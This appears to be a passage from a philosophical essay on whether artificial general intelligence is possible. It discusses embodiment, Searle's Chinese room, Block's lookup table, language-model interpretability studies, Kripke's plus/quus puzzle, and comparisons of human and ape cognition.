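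That would be true of a robot that could only try things at random. One that has learned how objects behave can predict the results of its actions before it tries them. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), a survey of robotics research, agrees that affordances depend on both the agent and its surroundings, and concludes that each robot has to learn them for itself. It describes models that learn affordances by predicting how the robot's actions will change the world. These models don't guarantee that a robot will find every use for an object, but people miss most uses too.

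Roli and colleagues point out that even in machine learning, designers choose the data and the measure of success. But designers can choose a measure of success without listing the ways to achieve it. They can reward a robot for opening coconuts without having thought of using an engine block to do it. Natural selection likewise favored survival and reproduction without specifying the tools that crows or humans would use.

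The best evidence on their side comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers let simple programs copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer. In simulations such as Tierra and Avida, the programs develop surprising strategies, including living off one another, but their growth in complexity always seems to level off. Roli and colleagues argue that this happens because the programs can exploit only what the programmers made exploitable. That may well be true of these small artificial worlds, but a robot acts in the same world as we do, and AGI doesn't have to evolve without limit.

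They also compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem. Any formal model will leave out some of the things an organism might do, and extending the model to include them will still leave out others. They note that arithmetic remains usable despite Gödel's theorem because the statements it cannot settle rarely matter in practice. If the gaps in a machine's abilities mattered just as rarely, they would not rule out AGI, and neither would the gap that Lucas claimed to find.

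### Whether intelligence needs a body

Chen and colleagues reject the idea that intelligence requires a body, calling it an anthropocentric bias that critics apply only to AI. They argue that people would accept a disembodied alien as intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also point out that Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Johnson describes them as trying to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have because of evolution.

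Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that this changes the definition. Chen and colleagues start from the usual definition of AGI, which already refers to humans, so he finds it odd that they dismiss a human ability as an anthropocentric requirement. If controlling one's movements is among the core cognitive abilities, the alien on the radio may be highly intelligent without meeting the definition.

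Story is right that "intelligent" and "able to do almost all human cognitive tasks" are different standards. Whether a text-only system meets the second depends on which parts of physical skill count as cognitive. Planning how to move a piano down a staircase probably does, and a system could do that in words. Feeling the weight shift and adjusting one's grip is harder to classify. If it counts, and so do the thousands of other things people do with their hands, a system without a body falls well short of "almost all". But that wouldn't show that AGI is impossible, because the system could be given a robot body.

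Conner objects that the examples miss the point of the demand. Its defenders think that general intelligence requires acting on one's surroundings and adapting to what happens. They don't insist on a human body, and many of them readily call some molluscs intelligent. Hawking acted on his surroundings and adapted to them all his life, with technical help, and he had learned about the world as a child who could walk and handle things. His case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but it provides little evidence about whether a system could acquire it without ever having moved.

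Language models are a more direct test, although they learn from the writing of people who have bodies and so get some of the benefit indirectly. A system can also act on its surroundings and adapt to the result without limbs. For example, a program that writes software can run it, read the error messages and try again. It won't learn how an egg feels in the hand by doing this, but a robot with pressure sensors in its fingers might.

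## Whether manipulating symbols can amount to understanding

Most of the arguments so far predict that machines will fail at some task, such as recognising a Gödel sentence, coping with a changed world or gripping an egg. John Searle's Chinese room argument predicts no such failure. Searle grants that a program might converse perfectly but denies that the computer running it would understand a word.

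Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer that he didn't. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

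### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese characters. He uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, identifying each one only by its shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call the incoming characters "questions" and the outgoing ones "answers". Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

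The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the premises as Searle stated them in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their form, not their meaning.
2. Human minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about the rain.
3. Form alone is not enough for meaning.

It follows that running a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind. The story of the room is meant to support premise 3.

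Critics also question what premise 1 implies about computers. A program on paper is purely formal, but a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. In Chalmers's parody of the argument, recipes are purely formal, form alone is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot produce a cake. Searle answers that the same program could run on almost anything, including water pipes, or stones on a roll of toilet paper, so any power that only one of these materials has can't come from the program. But the pipes and the stones would share the pattern of causes and effects that the program gives them, and his critics think this pattern may be what matters for understanding.

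### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

A common reply is that the man is only part of the system. He does the job of a computer's processor, and any understanding would belong to the whole, including the rule book and his notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know which character meant "hamburger".

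This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland disagrees, and points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. Another philosopher, David Cole, considers what would happen if someone asked the room, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would have nothing to do with Searle's height or breakfast. If the program did create understanding, that understanding would belong to a separate mind with its own memories and opinions. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule this out. None of this proves that the second mind exists, but it does mean that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence against it.

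Other critics accept that the room doesn't understand but think that a robot might. We know what hamburgers are partly because we have seen and eaten them, so perhaps a computer with cameras and arms could connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle replies that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Inside the room, he might be steering the robot's legs without knowing that the robot existed.

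The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this shows only that a link through an uncomprehending man is the wrong kind. According to one family of theories, an internal state means "kiwi" because it has the right causal connection to kiwis, whether or not anything inside the system knows about that connection. Searle rejects these theories and points out that the robot reply gives up the claim he was attacking, that a program is enough by itself for understanding. That is a fair point against some of his opponents, but people who want to build AGI don't need that claim and can give their machine a body.

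In another reply, a program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his argument has shifted from relying on what the man knows to relying on our feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. Someone who had never met a human might feel the same about cells that squirt chemicals at one another.

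Searle argues that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, much as leaves have the chemistry for photosynthesis. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. But he doesn't say what these powers are, so it is difficult to know what else has them. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with devices that responded in exactly the same way, the person would go on talking as before and would never report a change. Unless the devices shared the brain's powers, Searle would still have to say that the person's words had lost their meaning, gradually or suddenly.

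The room may also mislead us about scale. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word it writes. At one a second, a man in a room would need more than 6,000 years per word. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but he moves it far too slowly for them to be visible. The comparison is a reason not to rely on our intuition about the slow program, though it doesn't prove that a fast enough one would understand.

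### What the argument leaves open

Searle's Chinese room argument cannot show that AGI is impossible, because he assumes from the start that the program answers as well as a native speaker. He says that a system could have human capacities in some area without understanding anything, and gives his desk calculator as an example. A machine that did every job a person can do would be an AGI in the sense used here, and Searle could still deny that it understood any of them.

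Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. He saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain, perhaps using different chemistry. He denied only that something could understand *solely* because it ran the right program.

In everyday use, "understand" can also refer to an ability. We say a student understands long division if she can do problems she hasn't seen before, explain the steps and find the mistake in someone else's work. An AGI would need this kind of understanding, and tests can measure it. Critics who cite a chatbot's mistakes as proof that it doesn't understand usually mean this kind, though a system that never made a mistake could still lack understanding in Searle's sense.

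Searle later tied understanding closely to consciousness, but arguments about consciousness alone, such as Belrose's, do not establish what machines can do. If a task requires consciousness, a machine without it will fail at that task, and we can look for the failure.

### The lookup table

Searle's room leaves it unclear how the rule book works. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine whose workings are completely clear and which, Block argues, has no intelligence. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because there are finitely many words. To build the machine, a large team picks out every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them in it.

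The machine then only has to search its list. If the judge types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on. It would give a sensible reply to anything the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every joke it makes.

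Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its responses, not only on its capacity to respond sensibly. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games would be brilliant, but we would learn nothing from them about his skill at chess.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour already shows that it lacks intelligence, without any need to examine its inner workings. One might expect it to fail on questions about the latest news, for example. Block's answer to that particular worry is that someone who had spent 25 years on a desert island wouldn't know the news either.

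The more common reply is that the table is too big to exist. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

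He is right about that, but evidence is different from definition. A fingerprint on a glass is good evidence that a person touched it, even though the two aren't the same thing and a fingerprint can be faked. The size of the table matters because it rules out the table as an explanation of what any real machine does. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers of two bytes each has room to store about 20 billion twenty-word sentences of 100 bytes, a tiny fraction of even 10<sup>15</sup>. Models do memorise some passages, but one that responds sensibly to almost anything people type must mostly be using something more compact than a list of answers.

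One could therefore define intelligence as responding sensibly without an explosive amount of search. Block objects that human thinking might also need explosive amounts of search, but be used only on problems short enough to manage. He adds that anyone who includes such a condition has accepted his main claim, that the inner process matters. But that claim doesn't count against the possibility of AGI. Block says that if engineers gave a machine ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence isn't merely its parents'.

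Maudlin used the lookup table in 2026, in a comment at Daily Nous, against the claim that AGI already exists. In his view, we infer intelligence when it best explains behaviour, and a good inference uses everything we know. He gives the example of fruit in a grocery shop, where a quick look is enough to judge that it's real, unless we know that many people have been making convincing fakes. We know that a person has a human brain and that a computer doesn't, so he thinks it is fair, not biased, to draw different conclusions from the same answers.

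Maudlin answers the reply about size by saying that once we know an unintelligent system can produce good answers, how big it has to be is an open question. He adds that language models prove it can be smaller than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was about. The table is unintelligent because of how it works, so we need to know how language models work before we can conclude the same about them.

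Engineers built language models to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and in *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what they write, without mentioning understanding. He doesn't claim that AGI is impossible, but says that showing a system has it would require behaviour that the system's known mechanism can't fully explain. This condition is strange, because people would fail it if neuroscientists one day explained everything we say in terms of nerve cells. "Predicting the next word" also describes the task rather than the method, since a program might do it by recalling stored answers or by working them out.

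### The octopus and the inside of language models

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a language model cannot learn meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns to predict what each person will say. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying to one of them in the other's place.

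The octopus handles small talk well. Then the islander describes how to build a catapult for coconuts and asks what the octopus thinks of it. The octopus might get away with "Great idea!", because people often say such things. Finally the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, and they argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn it. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless.

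Today's models give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the prediction that systems trained mainly on text would fail with such requests. However, a model trained on millions of pages about animals and tools has far more information than an octopus that has read only two people's messages. Many current models also learn from images or from the results of running code, so an argument about training on form alone no longer applies to them. It is harder to say whether they have learned meanings in Bender and Koller's sense, but researchers can now look inside them to find out what they have learned.

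Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello, in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's. They trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but the model learned to continue games with moves that were almost always legal. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to identify what was on each square from the first model's internal activity, and it was correct for nearly every square.

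To test whether the model used this information, they altered its internal activity to match a board with one disc flipped, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. The model had apparently built something like an internal board because that helped it predict the text.

Larger models show similar structure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how one of the company's models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese,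 and found that it used much of the same internal processing in all three languages.

Such internal models can also be badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Its directions were almost always valid, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map they implied, they found streets that do not and could not exist. The model also performed badly when they forced it to take detours.

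At least some of the time, then, language models represent facts about the world and use them to work out answers, so they are not lookup tables. The taxi model shows that a system can do well on ordinary cases without an accurate representation, so Maudlin is right that we should look at more than output. But how accurately a system models something is a matter of degree, and engineers can hope to improve it. Searle would say that an internal board is only more symbols, so no experiment of this kind could change his mind.

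### The argument for an immaterial intellect

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a reply to the *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues, that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols. The letters of "love" are usually associated with the concept of love, so a program can produce convincing text without having the concept. In his view, better programs will produce a better imitation. He compares them to stage magicians, who, however good their show, use methods that can only produce an illusion of magic.

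The comparison with stage magic works poorly for abilities. A magician who seems to saw a woman in half has not really done so, but a program that seems to prove a theorem may have produced a real proof, which mathematicians can check. The comparison works better for understanding. But brain cells, like computers, respond only to physical properties such as voltages and chemicals. If that rules out understanding in computers, it seems to rule it out in brains too. Searle avoids this conclusion by attributing special causal powers to brains. Feser's tradition, which goes back to Aristotle and Aquinas, holds instead that the intellect is not physical.

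The philosopher James Ross gave the main modern argument for this view in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), and Feser has defended it. It has two premises:

1. No physical process ever fixes exactly one meaning.
2. Some thoughts do have exactly one meaning.

Those thoughts are therefore not physical processes. Catholic Answers' *Can AI Become Just Like Man* uses a popular version of this argument to conclude that understanding can't be purely computational.

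Premise 1 draws on a puzzle that Saul Kripke published in 1982 in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that this is wrong, because by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

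So you should have answered 5. Your past sums can't show which reading is right, since 2 + 3 is 5 and 20 + 30 is 50 on both. If you say you were following a rule, such as counting two heaps of stones together, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way, as an operation that matches ordinary counting for small heaps and gives 5 for larger ones.

Ross applied this to machines. A calculator that takes numbers of up to eight digits will never be given 100,000,000 or more. Everything it does therefore fits both addition and an operation that adds smaller numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is that large. A critic could object that its circuits matter too, because a machine for quus would need a part that checks for 57, and an ordinary calculator has no such part. This rules out many odd readings. But circuits wear out and make errors, and we can't say which results are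 errors unless we already know what the machine is supposed to compute. Also, no finite machine can handle every pair of numbers. Premise 1 is plausible if "exactly one meaning" has to cover infinitely many cases with no room for doubt.

Premise 2 then has to meet the same standard, and Kripke's puzzle was originally about people. His sceptic can examine everything in your mind, including feelings, images and instructions to yourself, and still finds nothing that settles whether you meant plus or quus. You make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for you to read before you die. The feeling that you mean addition and nothing else doesn't settle the question, because it would be just as strong in someone who meant something that differed only for numbers nobody will ever write down. Saying that an immaterial intellect grasps addition doesn't explain how, because we can still ask what makes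 an immaterial state about plus rather than quus.

Ross thought that denying premise 2 would be self-defeating. If nobody ever really adds or reasons by a valid rule, he argued, then nobody can trust an argument, including an argument against him. But people can mean addition in the ordinary sense, in which they learn it, use it reliably and correct one another's mistakes, without having a thought that settles infinitely many cases by itself. That seems enough for mathematics and for trusting arguments, and a physical system may also be able to mean addition in this sense.

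Even if Ross were right, his argument would concern what addition is, not whether a machine can get the right answer. A calculator that doesn't "really" add still gives 125. The argument would limit what machines can do only if some task were impossible without determinate thought. A commenter on Feser's article asked for a specific behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never display. Feser names none in the article, and says that further work on a program that makes mistakes may produce a more convincing simulation.

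### The theological objection

A believer might answer that God gave intellect to humans alone, which is the theological objection on Turing's list. Turing accepted no part of it, but he replied in theological terms. He said the objection implies a serious limit on God's power. Surely God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, presumably along with a brain good enough to use it, and he could do the same for a machine. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children.

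A reader of Feser's article makes the same suggestion about robots, and another answers that a machine is an artefact, with no nature except what its makers impose on it. Turing's reply shows that a belief in souls does not by itself rule out thinking machines, though it doesn't show that God would ever give a machine a soul. To rule them out on this ground, a believer must also claim to know where God would refuse to put a soul. Turing had little patience with such claims, and recalled that people had once quoted scripture against Copernicus.

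## Whether human and animal minds differ in kind or in degree

The view that God gave intellect to humans alone is partly a claim about animals, and Charles Darwin disputed that claim with evidence. In a chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871) titled *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, he argued that humans and the higher mammals do not differ fundamentally in their mental faculties. He granted that the difference in mental power was "enormous" but held that it was one of degree and not of kind, a view known as the continuity thesis. He pointed out that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is wider than that between an ape and a human, and that countless intermediate animals fill the wider gap.

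One can build an argument for the possibility of AGI on this thesis:

1. Human intelligence grew out of animal intelligence by small steps.
2. No small step could have added a wholly new ingredient.
3. Human intelligence therefore has no ingredient that animal intelligence lacks.
4. A machine could have every ingredient of animal intelligence.

It follows that human intelligence has no ingredient that a machine must lack. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, because Darwin's evidence concerns only the premises before it. Premise 2 is also less obvious than it looks, since small steps can add up to a sudden change, as when water heated one degree at a time eventually boils.

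### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, accept that humans evolved from other animals but argue that human minds work differently. Many animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but Penn and colleagues claim that only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, even preschool children understand that a bird is related to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although a bird doesn't look like a dog or a nest like a kennel.

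Psychologists often use a matching task to test whether animals can recognize when two pairs share the same relation. An animal that sees two identical shapes, AA, has to choose BB rather than CD. If it sees two different shapes, EF, it has to choose GH rather than JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test with pairs of items, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more items in each display.

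Penn and colleagues argue that an animal could pass a same-different test without any concept of sameness, by judging how varied each display looks. One measure of variety is entropy, which is 0 if all the items in a display are alike and log<sub>2</sub> n bits if all n items are different. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, which is easy to tell from 0, but two different icons have an entropy of only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from 0.

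A 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues fits this explanation. Two baboons and two people learned the task with 16 icons in each display, and the researchers then cut the sample display to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. The experiment had only four subjects, but this is the pattern we would expect if the baboons were judging variety.

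The best evidence that an animal can reason by analogy came from a chimpanzee called Sarah. In 1981 her trainers reported that she could complete analogies such as "padlock is to key as tin can is to can opener". Later tests with geometric figures suggested that she was counting the changes between figures, since she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling. By 2008 nobody had replicated her success with everyday objects.

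Most of the published replies to Penn and colleagues vigorously opposed them, according to Bownds (2008, *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*). Several critics cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Others accepted the gap but doubted that it was built in. Wasserman (2008, *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*) suggested that animals might reason better about relations if they had the right early experience. Lupyan (2008, *Taking symbols for granted?*) asked whether the gap comes from external systems of symbols, such as language.

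Penn and colleagues had already argued that language alone cannot explain the difference. They described a man who had lost the ability to produce or understand sentences but still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's beliefs. Language might have shaped his brain before he lost it, but they replied that this would not explain why language can reshape a human brain in this way and not an ape's, even after decades of attempts to teach apes language.

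### More capacity instead of a new faculty

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, offer an explanation that keeps Darwin's thesis. In their view, humans have a much greater capacity than other animals to store information and pass it between systems such as memory, attention and learning, but no special faculty for relations, language or social life.

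If this is right, humans should outperform other animals even on simple tasks with arbitrary objects, and they do. In one task, the animal has to pick the odd one out of three objects to find food. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while six-year-old children took an average of 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. Children can tell themselves "pick the odd one", so some of their advantage may come from language. But people also do better than baboons at watching a series of locations and tapping them in order. Baboons were consistently above chance only with three or four locations, whereas people managed six.

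An animal with a small memory may be unable to learn some patterns at all. The sequence ABAB repeats the unit AB, but a learner that can hold only three items at once will never have the whole sequence in mind. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four terms, so an animal with the same limit might fail every test of analogy because its memory is too small rather than because it lacks a special faculty for analogy.

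Cantlon and Piantadosi find a similar effect in language. In one project, researchers raised a bonobo and a child with comparable exposure to spoken English and a keyboard of symbols. During nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could follow new instructions such as "Put the ball on the pine needles" and tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". It had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which required it to remember more.

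They also draw on the theory of computation. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can check whether a string alternates between a and b. It can't check, for strings of every length, whether a string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, because a long enough run would exceed the number it can count to. If its memory can grow with the string, it can make this check without any new kind of operation. Brains of every species have limited memory, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it illustrates how a difference in degree can produce a difference in kind.

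This evidence makes it likely that human reasoning needs a large capacity. Adults who have to hold extra items in memory also shift to more concrete analogies, based on objects instead of relations. It is harder to establish whether capacity is enough by itself. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly. Until someone can measure it independently, a defender of the theory can explain any failure by saying that the task needed more capacity than the animal had.

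### The same tests for apes and children

If humans differed from apes only in having more general capacity, one might expect children to beat apes by about the same margin on every task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking hidden food or comparing quantities, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze.

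| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find hidden food | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to request hidden food | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall but succeeded about twice as often on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these skills help children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

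Much of the difference comes from copying a demonstrated solution, which the researchers tested with only three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. Humans also gave all the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, although Herrmann and colleagues say that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no evidence of this. The children also did better at several tasks about physical causes, so the researchers suggest that humans may instead be special in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

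Cantlon and Piantadosi explain the social gap by arguing that social learning needs more capacity than learning on one's own, because the learner has to keep up with somebody else. This is plausible, but they note that researchers rarely compare the two directly. The children in this study were under three and already far better at copying than the apes, which conflicts with a view Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, that an ape can do anything a human child can do until the age of about three.

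A small early advantage in learning from others could have large effects later. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) attributes human achievements to the sharing of information in communities rather than to innate brainpower. On this view, much of what separates an adult human from an adult chimpanzee is outside either brain, in what other people know and have written down.

### Recent evidence from apes

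Since 2025, several studies have found abilities in apes that people had often thought only humans had. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), chimpanzees chose between boxes, one of which contained food. In the first experiment, the weak evidence was a rattle from one box and the strong evidence was a view into another through a glass pane. Chimpanzees that got the weak evidence first tended to change their choice when they saw the strong evidence, while those that got the strong evidence first tended to keep theirs, so they were not just following the latest clue. In a second experiment, the weak evidence was an indirect visual clue, so trusting sight over sound would not have been enough to tell which evidence was stronger.

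The researchers concluded that chimpanzees explicitly weigh one piece of evidence against another. This matters because some philosophers hold that reflecting on one's reasons requires language. The evidence for such reasoning is weaker in other animals and in small children. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tested whether 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs would stop following an informant who had become unreliable. All three groups responded unselectively, though to different degrees.

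Wild bonobos combine their calls in ways that resemble simple phrases. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in bonobos*, analysed about 700 recordings and inferred each call's meaning from the situations in which bonobos made it. They found four types of combination whose meaning depended on the meanings of the parts. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other rather than simply add its own meaning. English phrases differ in the same way. A blond dancer is both blond and a dancer, but a bad dancer is bad at dancing and need not be a bad person. The bonobos' combinations had only two calls, whereas human sentences can be much longer.

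There is also some evidence that an ape can keep track of pretence. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo*, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye (2026) pretended to pour juice between empty containers and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the right place more often than he would have by chance. But he was a single animal with a lifetime of training in human symbols, so the result doesn't show that bonobos pretend in the wild.

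Experiments on strict logical inference have given weaker results. In one task, an experimenter hides food in one cup of each of two pairs and then reveals what is in one cup. If that cup is empty, its partner must contain food, and the ape should stay with the pair. If it contains food, its partner must be empty, and the ape should switch to the other pair. An ape that chose at random from the remaining three cups would switch two thirds of the time. In an earlier study, chimpanzees switched 52% of the time when the cup was empty and 85% when it contained food. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task in great apes* (2025) reports rates of 60% and 69% for great apes. They switched more often when they should have, but both rates are close to what guessing would produce.

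*Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Only one of 12 apes passed the first experiment, and that ape could have used a simpler strategy.

The continuity thesis predicts this kind of partial success, but the results don't settle the dispute with Penn and colleagues. None of these experiments tests whether an animal can see the same abstract relation in two very different situations, and animals with a weak grasp of logic may still be using a different process from ours.

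The two sides also agree in part. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that human thought is now qualitatively different. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, adds that the gap between human and animal minds looks like a break because all our close relatives have died out. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, there might be a gradual range of minds between chimpanzees and us. A sharp difference among living species could therefore have evolved gradually.

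### What continuity implies about machines

Continuity between human and animal minds counts against the idea that human reason had a separate origin. If God had given reason to humans alone, we would not particularly expect to find rudiments of it in chimpanzees. A believer such as Feser can answer that chimpanzees only seem to reason, because they have perception and memory but no concepts. That answer is consistent with the experiments, but it depends on a philosophical argument about what concepts are.

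However, every creature in the series from lamprey to human was alive. Showing that each one differs only slightly from the next doesn't show that something outside the series could have a mind. Birds probably evolved flight by small steps, but that didn't prove that a metal machine could fly. People learned that one could by studying how wings produce lift and building aeroplanes. Premise 4 needs the same kind of support, either from an account of what animal intelligence consists of or from machines that have it.

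Darwin's thesis that human and animal minds differ only in degree can also be used to argue that AGI is impossible. Jaeger and his colleagues think that all intelligence grew from the way organisms maintain themselves, starting with single cells. If human reasoning is a late addition to hunger, fear and movement, a computer may have the reasoning but lack what it developed from. Darwin's thesis makes this more plausible, because the more we share with other animals, the more of our intelligence might depend on things that no computer has.

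But a trait can evolve from something and no longer need it. Two of the small bones in our middle ears evolved from the jaw bones of our reptile-like ancestors, yet a microphone can detect sound without a jaw. Intelligence may likewise have evolved from self-maintenance and no longer depend on it, so its history can't show that a machine would need to maintain itself to be intelligent.

Studies of animal minds offer some support for premise 4. Honeybees use remembered landmarks to find their way home, and scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when. Penn and colleagues argue that bodily responses alone, without internal representations, can't explain abilities like these. They consider animal minds highly structured information-processing devices. If so, at least part of what we share with animals is something computers also do, though this doesn't show that it is the only part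 that matters.

### What a difference in kind would imply

Even if Penn and colleagues are right that humans have an ability no other animal shares, that would not show that machines must lack it. It is easy to program a computer to do the matching task that the baboons failed. The computer checks whether the two icons in the sample are the same, repeats the check for each choice, and picks the choice that gives the same result as the sample.

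Penn and colleagues say human minds approximate what computer scientists call a physical symbol system, which combines symbols into structures and manipulates them according to rules. Such a system represents "loves" separately from the people involved, so it can tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" and apply the same relation to anyone else. Conventional computer programs do this routinely. Penn and colleagues also think models combining symbols with neural networks may explain how the ability works in a brain.

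On their account, our most distinctive ability is among the easier ones for a computer to imitate. The abilities we share with other animals, such as recognising objects and moving among them, may be harder. This would help explain why computers could follow rules of logic long before they could reliably recognise a dog.

Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory also supports the case for artificial general intelligence, since engineers can increase a computer's memory and processing power. They cite the fact that neural networks improve as they get larger as evidence that greater capacity can produce new abilities, but note that researchers dispute whether these networks reason as humans do. However, their theory explains how a primate mind became a human one. Greater capacity would produce a humanlike mind in a machine only if the machine already had whatever the primate mind started with.

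A difference in kind between human and animal minds would rule out AGI on a digital computer only if it involved an ability that no computation could produce. Penrose claims that mathematical understanding is such an ability. If he were right, computers would lack it even if chimpanzees had a little of it, so the case against AGI would rest on his argument and not on any comparison between humans and apes.

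## Brain size, encephalisation and what they imply for machines

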